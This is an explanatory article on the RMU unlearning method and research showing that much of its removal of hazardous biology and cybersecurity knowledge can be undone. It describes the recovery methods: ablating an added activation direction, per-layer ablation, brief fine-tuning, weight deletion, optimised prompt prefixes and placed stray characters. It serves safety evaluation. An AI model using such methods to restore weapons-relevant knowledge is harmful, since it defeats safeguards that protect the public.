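# "Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow": Arditi and Chughtai's analysis of a method for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

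## What RMU does and what its authors claimed in March 2024

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a trained language model. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and several dozen colleagues developed it in 2024 alongside WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. RMU lowered scores on the biology and cybersecurity parts of the test nearly to the level of guessing, while preserving most of the model's other abilities. In July 2024, interpretability researchers Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai published a short note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tracing much of that effect to a single large vector that they could remove.

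Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses certain knowledge but keeps the rest. For privacy or copyright, it usually starts with a known set of documents to erase. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) aimed instead to remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge using limited samples from it.

### Why remove knowledge at all

Developers normally make chat models safe by training them to refuse dangerous requests. These models still have the dangerous knowledge, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get past the refusal. A model without the knowledge could not reveal it, however clever the prompt. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind the project, made this the main selling point in its launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*. The announcement said that existing safeguards only suppress hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning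 methods remove it "from the model altogether".

The team measured success with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test designed not to teach anyone to make a weapon. It is a proxy because its questions cover knowledge related to the dangerous material or a component of it, and experts removed any question they judged sensitive. The current version has 3,668 four-choice questions (1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry), down from 4,157 at launch. Random guessing scores 25%.

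To check whether the public questions were a useful proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

### The parts of a language model that matter here

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in Zephyr-7B). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a smaller network that processes each token's vector separately.

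Each block adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector is a running sum that builds up from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. On a WMDP question, the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit.

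A vector has a direction and a length, which mathematicians call its norm. RMU manipulates both.

### The two losses

RMU is a form of fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a finished model. It uses two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove. For biology, Li and colleagues used the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from the code-hosting site GitHub and filtered them for relevance with another language model. The retain set represents everything the model should keep, for which they used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles.

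Training starts from two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other changes. Call the frozen copy's activation for some token, at one chosen layer, a, and the changing copy's activation for the same token at the same layer a′. The forget loss, averaged over the tokens of the forget set, is

L_forget = ‖a′ − c·u‖²

Here u is a vector of length 1 that the researchers draw at random before training and then hold fixed, and c is a number that sets how long the target should be. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and the target c·u, so training pushes every token of hazardous text towards one and the same point. The retain loss, averaged over the tokens of the retain set, is

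L_retain = ‖a′ − a‖²

This term penalises any departure from the original model on ordinary text. Training minimises the weighted sum

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

where a larger α protects ordinary text more strongly. For Zephyr-7B the team set α to 1,200.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper on a rival method, explains why moving activations to a random point should damage the model's answers. If all the tokens of the forget set reach the target, the later layers receive the same vector whatever the text was about, so the model cannot give different answers to questions about two different viruses. The paper still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods.

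The constant c has to be chosen carefully because the norm of the activations varies with the input and the layer. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) discusses this variation in an independent analysis that treats the forced change in the activation as noise entering the rest of the network. Li and colleagues chose c by search, using 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

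The team computed both of RMU's losses at a single early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B and the fifteenth in Yi-34B. They updated only the MLP blocks in that layer and the two before it, because they believed a model's knowledge is stored in those blocks. Updating so few weights saves a good deal of memory, which made it practical to apply RMU to a model with 34 billion parameters. Training is also short; the team's search covered runs of 150 to 500 batches of text.

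RMU does not change any layer after the chosen one, so those layers still hold whatever information they had about pathogens or software exploits. Only their input changes. The three edited layers cannot push all activations to c·u, because that would make the retain loss large. To keep both loss terms low, they have to respond differently to hazardous and ordinary text.

### From CUT to RMU

In March 2024, Li and colleagues released a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), which preceded RMU. They took a keyword such as "bioterrorism" and recorded the model's activations on two short prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice at the subject and the other that it was an expert. They then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a vector meant to represent the absence of knowledge. CUT's forget loss pushed the model's activations on hazardous text from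 their original values in the direction of that vector. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the Center for AI Safety described this as retraining models "to behave like novices".

Li and colleagues then varied the parts of the method and found that this explanation was wrong. CUT worked because it increased the norm of the activations, not because of the particular direction, and a random vector of the same length worked equally well. So they dropped the novice and expert prompts, kept the long vector, and renamed the method. In their measurements on Yi-34B, the activations on hazardous text "blow up" after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless text from the same subjects stay close to their original size.

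This is an important concession, although it sits in an appendix. A vector pointing from "expert" to "novice" might have put the model into something like a state of ignorance. A random vector has no such meaning, so it can only overwhelm or replace the existing signal. The two performed equally well, which suggests that CUT had been doing the same.

### Results

In the revised paper of May 2024, Li and colleagues reported results for RMU on three models. Besides WMDP, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to check that the models had kept their general knowledge. The figures below are percentages of correct answers before and after RMU.

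| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU removed roughly five sixths of Zephyr-7B's margin above guessing in both biology and cybersecurity, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality marked out of ten, fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. Chemistry serves as a control because the team did not try to unlearn it, unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Chem stayed at 45.8.

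Three older unlearning methods did far worse on the same model. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, reduced the model's WMDP-Bio score to 43.8, but it also lowered its MMLU score by seven points and left it barely able to hold a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.43.

The last two rows of the table show that RMU also removed harmless knowledge. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, yet Zephyr-7B fell to the level of guessing on them, and it lost half of its margin above guessing in computer security. Scores fell much less in college biology (68.1 to 63.2) and college computer science (50.0 to 49.0), so the damage was concentrated in the subjects closest to the target. Li and colleagues attributed it to the retain set, which was general Wikipedia text and gave the training no examples of harmless virology to protect. They had collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing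 texts, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because text so close to the forget set retaught the model what it was supposed to lose.

For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged 20 of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions to be harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. A perfectly precise unlearning method would not affect a model's answers to those 20, so a model that starts at 58% accuracy would ideally score about 30% after unlearning, not 25%. By the same calculation, the ideal score for Zephyr-7B, which started at 44.0%, is 28%, almost exactly where RMU left it. This does not prove that the remaining correct answers were to harmless questions, but it means that a score a few points above 25% on WMDP-Cyber is not in itself a sign of failure.

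### Evidence that the knowledge was gone

A model that scores low on a multiple-choice test may have lost the tested knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but fail to express it. Li and colleagues raised this problem and ran two tests to address it.

In the first test, they trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input and try to predict something from them, in this case which of the four answers is correct. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer. If the model still worked out the right answer internally and merely declined to give it, a probe should have detected that. The probes did only slightly better than chance. The March paper concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially" and that it altered the model deeply enough to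 prevent recall. That conclusion is stronger than the result allows, because a probe can find only what the activations contain while the model runs in its altered state. With the early layers sending a near-constant vector upwards, later layers may never use what their weights still store.

The second test attacked the model with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that adjusts a string of tokens at the end of a prompt until the model begins to comply with the request. The researchers took one question from WMDP-Bio and one from WMDP-Cyber, reworded them so that the ordinary Yi-34B refused to answer, and ran the search. It succeeded against the ordinary model in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor. The researchers tested only two questions on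 one model, and they called the experiment qualitative. In the launch announcement, the Center for AI Safety wrote without qualification that, after unlearning, "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information".

### Caveats and threat model

Li and colleagues are more cautious in the revised paper than in the announcement, conceding in an appendix that RMU "is unable to prevent finetuning from recovering performance".

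The admission rests on a single experiment, in which they applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set and found that its performance on WMDP-Cyber recovered. They ran this experiment with the first release of the method and did not repeat it with the final one, but they concluded that RMU, too, does not reduce the risk from models whose weights anyone can download. Because the forget set contains the material that the model was meant to lose, some of the recovery could be new learning rather than the return of hidden knowledge.

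Li and colleagues did not regard this as a defeat, because their threat model, their assumptions about what an adversary can access and do, excluded it. They assumed a company that keeps its model's weights private and serves the model through an API, an interface for sending and receiving text. An adversary sees output tokens and perhaps logits, but never activations or weights. Even if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply unlearning afterward, just before serving the model. Vetted users such as vaccine researchers or security professionals could still have access to the original model, which would reduce the impact of the losses in virology and computer security. They wrote that malicious actors could "trivially" put the knowledge back into open models.

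Li and colleagues also warned that WMDP is a fixed list of questions in a changing field, and that relying on it alone could create a false sense of safety. In the abstract of the paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, they suggested only that unlearning "may be a concrete path towards reducing malicious use".

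## The July 2024 note: finding the added direction and removing it

Andy Arditi posted *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* on the forum LessWrong on 23 July 2024, describing it as an informal research note based on a few days of exploration. The note came out of Ethan Perez's group at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme in which newcomers to AI safety research work under experienced mentors. Arditi ran all the experiments and wrote the text, and Bilal Chughtai suggested experiments and gave feedback.

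Li and colleagues had published their code and trained models, so the work could go quickly. Arditi and Chughtai studied one pair of models, the original Zephyr-7B and the version that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity. The two differ only in what RMU changed, so any difference in their activations on the same prompt comes from RMU.

### The precedent: a direction for refusal

The note's main tool came from Arditi's earlier work on how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and six co-authors published a paper on this in June 2024, after previewing it in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. Many interpretability researchers suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Arditi's group found one such direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations made models answer harmful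 requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

Later research has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 in which researchers found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and reports a distinct direction for each, with some components of refusal surviving ablation. RMU is a simpler case because Li and colleagues wrote a fixed vector into its training objective, whereas nobody designed refusal training to produce a single direction. A search for one dominant direction in RMU had a good chance of succeeding for that reason.

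### From gibberish to a vector

The RMU model answers hazardous questions with gibberish rather than a refusal or a plausible wrong answer. In one case it produced a single short word followed by a long run of blank lines. Arditi and Chughtai expected this from a model with scrambled activations, and they then examined the activations.

They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through both models and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt, layer by layer. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, dropped sharply at the start of layer 8. The norm of the RMU model's activations also jumped there. Both changes appeared where training had targeted the activations, since the start of layer 8 is the same place as the end of layer 7, where Li and colleagues had computed the two losses.

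The last token is a natural place to look because the model's next word depends on it. It is also likely to show RMU's effect wherever the hazardous term appears in the prompt. Łucki, Wei and colleagues observed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that an RMU model's activations are distorted for every token after a term it treats as hazardous.

Arditi and Chughtai inferred from the jump in norm and the change in direction that the RMU model adds a large, roughly constant vector to the residual stream just before layer 8 on hazardous text, and adds nothing on other text. They called this vector "junk".

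To estimate its direction, they ran both models on a set of hazardous prompts, averaged each model's activations at the last token, and subtracted one average from the other:

û ∝ mean(a′) − mean(a)

As before, a is the original model's activation and a′ is the RMU model's. The symbol ∝ means that only the direction of the difference matters, so û is the difference scaled to length 1. Both models read the same prompts, so effects specific to one prompt tend to cancel, leaving the change that RMU makes on every prompt. Arditi and Chughtai computed û separately for biology and cybersecurity, which gave two junk directions.

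The result approximates the random vector u used in training. If training had reached its target exactly, a′ would equal c·u on all hazardous text, and the difference would be c·u minus the average original activation. That difference points in almost the same direction as u only if c·u is much longer than that average.

### Directional ablation

Having estimated the junk direction, Arditi and Chughtai prevented the model from using it. Directional ablation replaces each activation h with

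h − û(û·h)

The dot product û·h measures how far h extends along û. Subtracting that much of û removes the component in the junk direction and leaves the rest of h unchanged. The residual stream is a running sum, so junk added before layer 8 would otherwise carry through to the end. Arditi and Chughtai therefore applied the operation to activations throughout the model. For the RMU model, they removed both junk directions together. The operation involves no training, and editing the weights so that no block adds anything along û has the same effect.

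For example, suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, û is (0, 1), and the original model's activation on a hazardous question is (2, 1). RMU adds ten units of junk along û, which makes the activation (2, 11). The norm rises from 2.2 to 11.2, and the cosine similarity to the original falls to 0.6, much as in the comparison of the two Zephyr models.

The 2 is still there, but the later layers can hardly use it, because each block in a model like Zephyr-7B first rescales its input to a standard length. Rescaled to length 1, the original vector becomes (0.89, 0.45) and the one with junk becomes (0.18, 0.98), so the first number is only a fifth as large with the junk as without it.

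Ablation turns (2, 11) into (2, 0). The first number is again the larger of the two, the norm is close to the original, and the cosine similarity with the original vector rises to 0.89. But the second number was 1 before RMU and is now 0, because the formula removes everything along û, including the part that was already there in the original model.

A real residual stream has several thousand numbers per token, so removing one or two directions probably does little damage. Łucki and colleagues later removed directions from the same RMU model and measured 57.3% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, compared with 57.1% without the intervention.

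### What the ablation brought back

After Arditi and Chughtai removed the junk directions, the RMU model mostly wrote coherent text again on hazardous prompts, and its activations moved back towards the original model's in both direction and norm. A model can write fluently about a subject it knows nothing about, so neither change proves that the hazardous knowledge had returned. To test for that knowledge, they ran the ablated model on WMDP.

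They reported the outcome as the share of the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy after RMU) / (original accuracy − accuracy after RMU)

A value of 0% means that the ablation left the score unchanged, and 100% means that it undid all of RMU's effect. The ablation recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores in Li and colleagues' paper, that is an estimated 23 of the 32.5 percentage points that Zephyr-7B lost to RMU in biology, and 7 of the 15.8 it lost in cybersecurity.

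| Test | Original accuracy | After RMU | Gap recovered | After ablation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% | 31.2% | about 71% | about 54% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% | 28.2% | about 45% | about 35% |

The estimate for biology agrees with the 54.2% that Łucki and colleagues give for this single-direction method.

This result bears on Li and colleagues' conclusion that RMU did more than hide the knowledge. Their linear probes had read the activations only while the junk was in the residual stream. Ablation gives the later layers a usable input again, and in biology the model recovers most of the lost answers. Since ablation adds no facts about pathogens or software, the knowledge behind those answers must still have been in the RMU model's weights.

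The recovery also shows that training fell short of its target. If the activation on every hazardous token had reached c·u, (2, 1) in the two-number example would have become (0, 11), and ablation would have left (0, 0), from which no later layer could recover the question. Instead, much of the original signal survived alongside the junk. The trained model is better described as adding a vector to the original activation than as replacing it, although the loss formula specifies replacement.

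### The answers that stayed lost

Some of the ablated model's answers were fluent but wrong. When a test prompt asked for a detail about resistance to an antiviral drug, the original Zephyr-7B gave a specific answer and the RMU model gave gibberish. The ablated model wrote a well-formed sentence denying that what the prompt asked about was known to exist. Its answer to a prompt about processors and software exploits was also coherent but different from the original model's. Arditi and Chughtai took such differences as a sign that RMU had done more than add junk.

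Arditi and Chughtai divided RMU's effect into shallow unlearning, which disappears when the added direction is removed, and deep unlearning, which remains. By their figures, deep unlearning accounts for about 29% of the lost accuracy in biology and 55% in cybersecurity.

In a footnote they offered a hypothesis about its cause. Each of the thousands of neurons in an MLP block has input weights, which determine what makes it fire, and output weights, which determine the vector it then adds to the residual stream. According to Arditi and Chughtai, Li and colleagues' code changes only the output weights. Training therefore cannot create new detectors for hazardous text. It has to use neurons that already fire on such text and shift their outputs towards the junk direction.

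Those neurons presumably did something useful before RMU. Suppose one of them used to add (1, 0) to the two-number stream whenever a certain virus came up, and after RMU it adds (0.2, 3). Ablation removes the 3 but does not restore the missing 0.8. If the neuron's old output helped the model recall a fact about the virus, that contribution is gone from the weights.

The idea fits what RMU is known to change, and it would explain why fluency came back more fully than knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments to check it were inconclusive.

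The remaining gap may also have causes other than lost knowledge. The estimate of û is imperfect, so some junk may survive the ablation, which also discards a little of the original signal. RMU may also alter hazardous activations in ways that no single direction captures. All of these would count as deep unlearning under the note's definition, which covers whatever one particular intervention failed to restore. The 29% and 55% figures are therefore better read as upper limits on how much knowledge RMU removed. Łucki and colleagues' later experiments support this reading for biology, where removing a separate direction at each layer raised accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score.

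### Does "mostly" fit?

The title's "mostly shallow" is accurate for biology, where removing the added direction undid well over half of RMU's effect. In cybersecurity, removing it undid less than half, so "partly shallow" would have been fairer on that test alone. Arditi and Chughtai are more careful in the body of the note, where they describe both the shallow part and the deep part as "a significant fraction".

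Taken together, the two tests give some support to the title's claim that the unlearning is mostly shallow. Based on the published accuracies, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's correct answers by about 414 on the 1,273 biology questions and about 314 on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Ablation recovered roughly 294 and 141 of them, or 60% of the total. These are net figures calculated from rounded percentages, so they allow only a rough conclusion.

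The cybersecurity result is also less reliable than the biology one. Zephyr-7B knew less about cybersecurity before unlearning, so RMU had less to remove, and a one-point change in accuracy shifts the share of the gap recovered by about six percentage points, compared with three in biology. Łucki and colleagues call the cybersecurity results more volatile and put their main emphasis on biology for this reason.

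### Limits of the experiment

Arditi and Chughtai studied one 7-billion-parameter model and its unlearned copy. Li and colleagues had also applied RMU to Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, with a much longer target vector, and the note does not show whether ablation would work as well on those models. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that a later repeat on another small model, Llama-3-8B, recovered 57% of the gap in biology.

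The method also requires the original model, because the junk direction is a difference between two models' activations. Anyone who has the original can simply ask it the hazardous question, so the procedure is nearly pointless as a practical attack, but it is useful for diagnosing what RMU did to the weights. It also requires white-box access, the ability to read and change activations, which Li and colleagues had excluded from their threat model. Łucki and colleagues later showed that a variant can work without the original model by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous and harmless text.

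The WMDP scores measure how often the model ranks the right letter highest on a multiple-choice test, which is narrower than usable knowledge. The rise from 31% to about 54% does not show that the ablated model could explain the underlying facts correctly, and its fluent denial on the antiviral question is a reason to doubt that it could. In the Llama-3-8B repeat, only 40% of a small sample of answers that changed after ablation came with reasoning that supported the correct choice.

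## Replies and repeat tests, 2024 to 2026

The WMDP team responded in the comments under *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. An author of the WMDP paper, apparently Nathaniel Li, replied first. He thanked Arditi and Chughtai and said the paper's threat model was mostly fine-tuning through an API, so the team had examined only linear probes and the GCG prompt search. He also credited Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, with showing that fine-tuning on a little unrelated text could also bring back WMDP scores.

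In a later comment, one of the paper's authors said the team had in fact acknowledged a weakness to white-box attacks and had demonstrated it with an experiment in which fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score. The correction is fair, although Arditi and Chughtai had recovered answers without any training, which the paper had not tried. An account named Dan H, apparently Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last-listed author, pointed to months of work on safeguards that survive changes to the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) describe that work in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

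### Unlearning or circuit breaking?

Li also wondered whether RMU should still be called unlearning or was closer to a robust kind of refusal, and suggested "circuit breaking" as a better description. The term comes from a June 2024 paper in which Andy Zou and colleagues, several of them also WMDP authors, extended RMU to a wider range of harms. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes the model's internal activations instead of teaching it to write a refusal. Łucki and colleagues describe it as making activations perpendicular to the directions that represent unwanted concepts, whereas RMU pushes them towards one random point. The name also implies less than "unlearning", since an electrical circuit breaker interrupts the current but leaves the power supply in place.

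Arditi replied by distinguishing two ways of stopping harmful output. Refusal works like a classifier in front of the model. The model refuses prompts it classifies as harmful, and a jailbreak succeeds by changing that classification, because the capability is still intact. Unlearning and circuit breaking aim to interfere with the capability itself, so that getting past the classifier doesn't help an attacker. Arditi called the first approach shallow and the second deep, but presented this as a personal way of thinking, not agreed terminology.

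RMU is not clearly on the deep side of that line. The model adds junk to its activations only on hazardous text, so it must contain some kind of detector, which someone may be able to fool. Łucki and colleagues tried to do this by adding stray characters to the questions. Scattering the characters throughout hardly changed the RMU model's WMDP score. When they placed the characters where the activations leaned towards the junk direction, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same garbled biology questions. Garbling can also hurt the original model, so the small difference does not by itself show that the RMU model regained the original's score on ungarbled questions. It does show that RMU shares the weakness Arditi had ascribed to refusal, since much of the capability remains once the detector is bypassed.

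### Was the rest of the gap deep unlearning?

Arditi and Chughtai had recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, and had called the remainder deep unlearning. In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Princeton tested the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B with a wider set of tools. They also set a stricter standard, under which unlearning for safety fails if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge.

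Their main change to the note's method was to compute a separate direction for each layer. They ran the original and unlearned models on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from the forget set, and took the difference between the two models' average outputs at each layer. The table gives their accuracies and the gap recovered, which is calculated with the note's formula.

| Model or intervention | WMDP-Bio | Gap recovered | WMDP-Cyber | Gap recovered |
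|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 64.4% | | 42.6% | |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 0% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One direction removed, as in the note | 54.2% | 70% | | |
| One direction removed per layer | 64.7% | 101% | 41.6% | 93% |
| Per layer, using only the unlearned model and Wikipedia text | 52.5% | 66% | 37.3% | 64% |
| Per layer, using only the unlearned model and MMLU questions | 54.6% | 72% | 39.3% | 78% |
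| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 92% | | |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 94% | 41.7% | 94% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 70% | 41.8% | 95% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 70% | 35.3% | 51% |

Removing one direction per layer brought the biology score back to its original level. It ended 0.3 points higher, but that difference is about four questions, too few to be meaningful. The cybersecurity score ended one point below its original level, a difference of about 20 questions out of 1,987, which could also be chance.

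Further tests narrowed down where the single direction had fallen short. Ablation at only the three layers that RMU had edited fully restored biology performance, while ablation at only the last of the three gave 56.7%, not far above the note's result. This is probably because the edited layers do not all push in exactly the same direction. A direction measured after the last layer would then miss part of the disturbance in the first two, and each following layer would compute with a disturbed input.

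The removed directions could not themselves have supplied the answers, even though Łucki and colleagues calculated them partly from the original model, which still contained the knowledge. Ablation deletes the same component from the activations whatever the question is, so it cannot supply B as the answer to one question and D as the answer to another. If its only effect were to favour one letter, the model would get roughly a quarter of the 1,273 biology questions right. To reach 64.7%, the model has to treat each question differently, and it can do that only by using the text of the question and the knowledge in its own weights.

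The two runs without the original model address the remaining doubt, because no information from that model could have affected their results. They still recovered at least about two thirds of the gap in both subjects. They also reduced general ability somewhat, with MMLU scores falling from 57.1% to between 52.4% and 54.7%.

Most of what Arditi and Chughtai counted as deep unlearning was therefore junk that remained after they ablated a single direction. Very little lost accuracy is left for their hypothesis about repurposed neurons to explain. The hypothesis could still be true of individual neurons if other parts of the network hold the same facts. Even with equal totals, the original and ablated models may have answered different questions correctly.

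### Recovery by other routes

The other rows of the table support the same conclusion but have different weaknesses. The retain set for biology consists of papers chosen to exclude the hazardous material, and training on ten examples from it recovered 92% of the gap while lowering the MMLU score by less than two points. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model. This is a serious objection to training on a large part of the forget set, but a much weaker one to training on ten harmless examples, and it does not apply to ablation, which involves no training.

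Deleting weights is also unlikely to teach a model anything new. Łucki and colleagues removed the 0.9% of weights that they found mattered on hazardous text but not for general ability. Accuracy rose by 24 points in biology and returned almost to the original level in cybersecurity.

For comparison, the group trained another copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous biology questions, using a standard safety-training method called direct preference optimisation. That model's WMDP-Bio score dropped to 27.9%, and removing a direction per layer raised it to 50.7%, recovering about 62% of the loss. By this test, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. RMU did better against the logit lens, which reads off a model's preferred answer at an intermediate layer. The logit lens scored 31.8% on the RMU model and 48.2% on the refusal-trained one. Łucki and colleagues concluded that current unlearning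 methods mostly obscure knowledge, as safety training does, and questioned whether these methods offer any practical advantage over safety training.

### How the added vector spoils the answers

If the knowledge was still in the weights, why did the unlearned model do no better than a guesser? Dang Huu-Tien and three co-authors gave a mathematical account in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that RMU succeeds in moving the activation of every hazardous token to the target c·u, apart from a small random error ε. To a first approximation, the scores for the next token are then

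logits ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

g is all the later layers combined, J is how strongly their output responds to small changes in their input, and W is the final step that turns a vector into logits. The first term is identical for every hazardous question, so only the second can vary, and that variation is random if ε is random.

A model in this state should be unsure of what it writes. Dang's group had Zephyr-7B and its RMU version generate 30 tokens for each of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and recorded the highest logit at each step. The RMU model's values were lower and varied less. The group also found that RMU worked well in the early layers and failed in the middle and later ones, where the original activations were longer than the target vector. This agrees with the note's account of a signal being overwhelmed by something larger.

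The ablation results, however, contradict the assumption that the error term ε is random. Łucki and colleagues could recover the original accuracy only because ε still contains information about the question.

The same analysis explains why the GCG search produced only gibberish in the WMDP team's test. GCG chooses tokens by calculating how small changes to the prompt would alter the model's output. In an RMU model, the activations barely depend on the prompt once the junk appears, so those calculations give the search almost no guidance. Dang's group took this as evidence of robustness, but Łucki and colleagues saw it as a flaw in the test and changed the search to look for text that stops the junk from appearing. A prefix optimised on six questions raised accuracy across all of WMDP-Bio to 53.9%.

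An API customer could type such a prefix, so this result is closer to Li and colleagues' threat model than the ablations are. Finding the prefix, however, required access to the unlearned model's internals and a copy of the original model. With the prefix, the model answered questions again, but often wrongly and with too much confidence.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy's *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) tested the idea of a detector plus an injected vector more directly, using a method other than RMU. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a detector, which determines when it fires, and a direction, which it adds to the activations. The researchers chose features that fire on biology text in two small Gemma models from Google. Whenever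 one fired, they set it to a large negative value, which injected a large vector into the residual stream. In a case study of one feature, setting it to zero instead had no noticeable effect.

They then kept the biology detectors but swapped in the directions of randomly chosen features. If any large vector would work, the swap should have made no difference. That was the result in the older model, gemma-2b-it, but in gemma-2-2b-it the random directions removed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. Adding any large vector to the residual stream is therefore enough in the older model, but the particular direction matters in the newer one. The experiment can't show whether the direction matters for RMU, because RMU's training adapts three layers to the random vector. But Farrell and colleagues also applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, and the resulting model answered "A" to 62% of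 the questions, against 25% for the original. Dang's formula predicts a strong preference for one letter when its first term, which never changes, outweighs the second.

### The repeat on Llama-3-8B

All the ablations so far used one unlearned model. In August 2026, a participant in a project course run by BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, repeated the note's method on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. Ablation raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, recovering 57% of the drop caused by unlearning. Another version, ILU-RMU, added ILU to the training, which is meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. Ablation raised its score from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering 61% of the drop.

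The repeat included a check that the note did not report. Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way as the real one, produced no significant recovery, so the gain depends on finding the right direction. MMLU scores stayed flat when the real direction was removed. Like the note, the repeat did not compute a separate direction for each edited layer, so the unrecovered 43% is no better evidence of deep unlearning than the unrecovered 29% in Zephyr-7B.

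Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised the RMU version's score to 69.5%, recovering 92% of the gap. This weakens a possible objection to the earlier fine-tuning result, that harmless biology papers might still hint at hazardous biology. The ILU-RMU version resisted fine-tuning better, recovering 61%, but this gave it no extra protection from ablation.

One experiment bears on Li's question about refusal. In the ILU-RMU model, removing the direction that controls refusal cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero. The WMDP-Bio score did not rise, and the margin of error ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. So, at least in this model, the mechanism that blocks WMDP-Bio answers is separate from ordinary refusal, though it can be removed in much the same way. A clean test was not possible in the plain RMU model because no direction fully controlled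 refusal.

### How much knowledge came back?

The Llama-3-8B repeat also included a check of the models' reasoning. In a sample of questions that the models answered correctly only after ablation, 40% of the RMU model's answers and 47% of the ILU-RMU model's came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. In most of the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen letter or made no sense. On these figures alone, the estimate of recovered knowledge would fall by more than half.

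The fairer comparison is with questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after ablation, where the reasoning was sound in 63% and 60% of cases. Much of the incoherence is therefore common to the unlearned models' answers in general. Newly correct answers were about two thirds to three quarters as likely as the others to have sound reasoning, though the samples were small enough for chance to explain some of that difference. Lucky guesses also explain some of the unsound reasoning. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, a score of 53.9% means that it knows about 39% of the answers and guesses another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its correct answers would be guesses.

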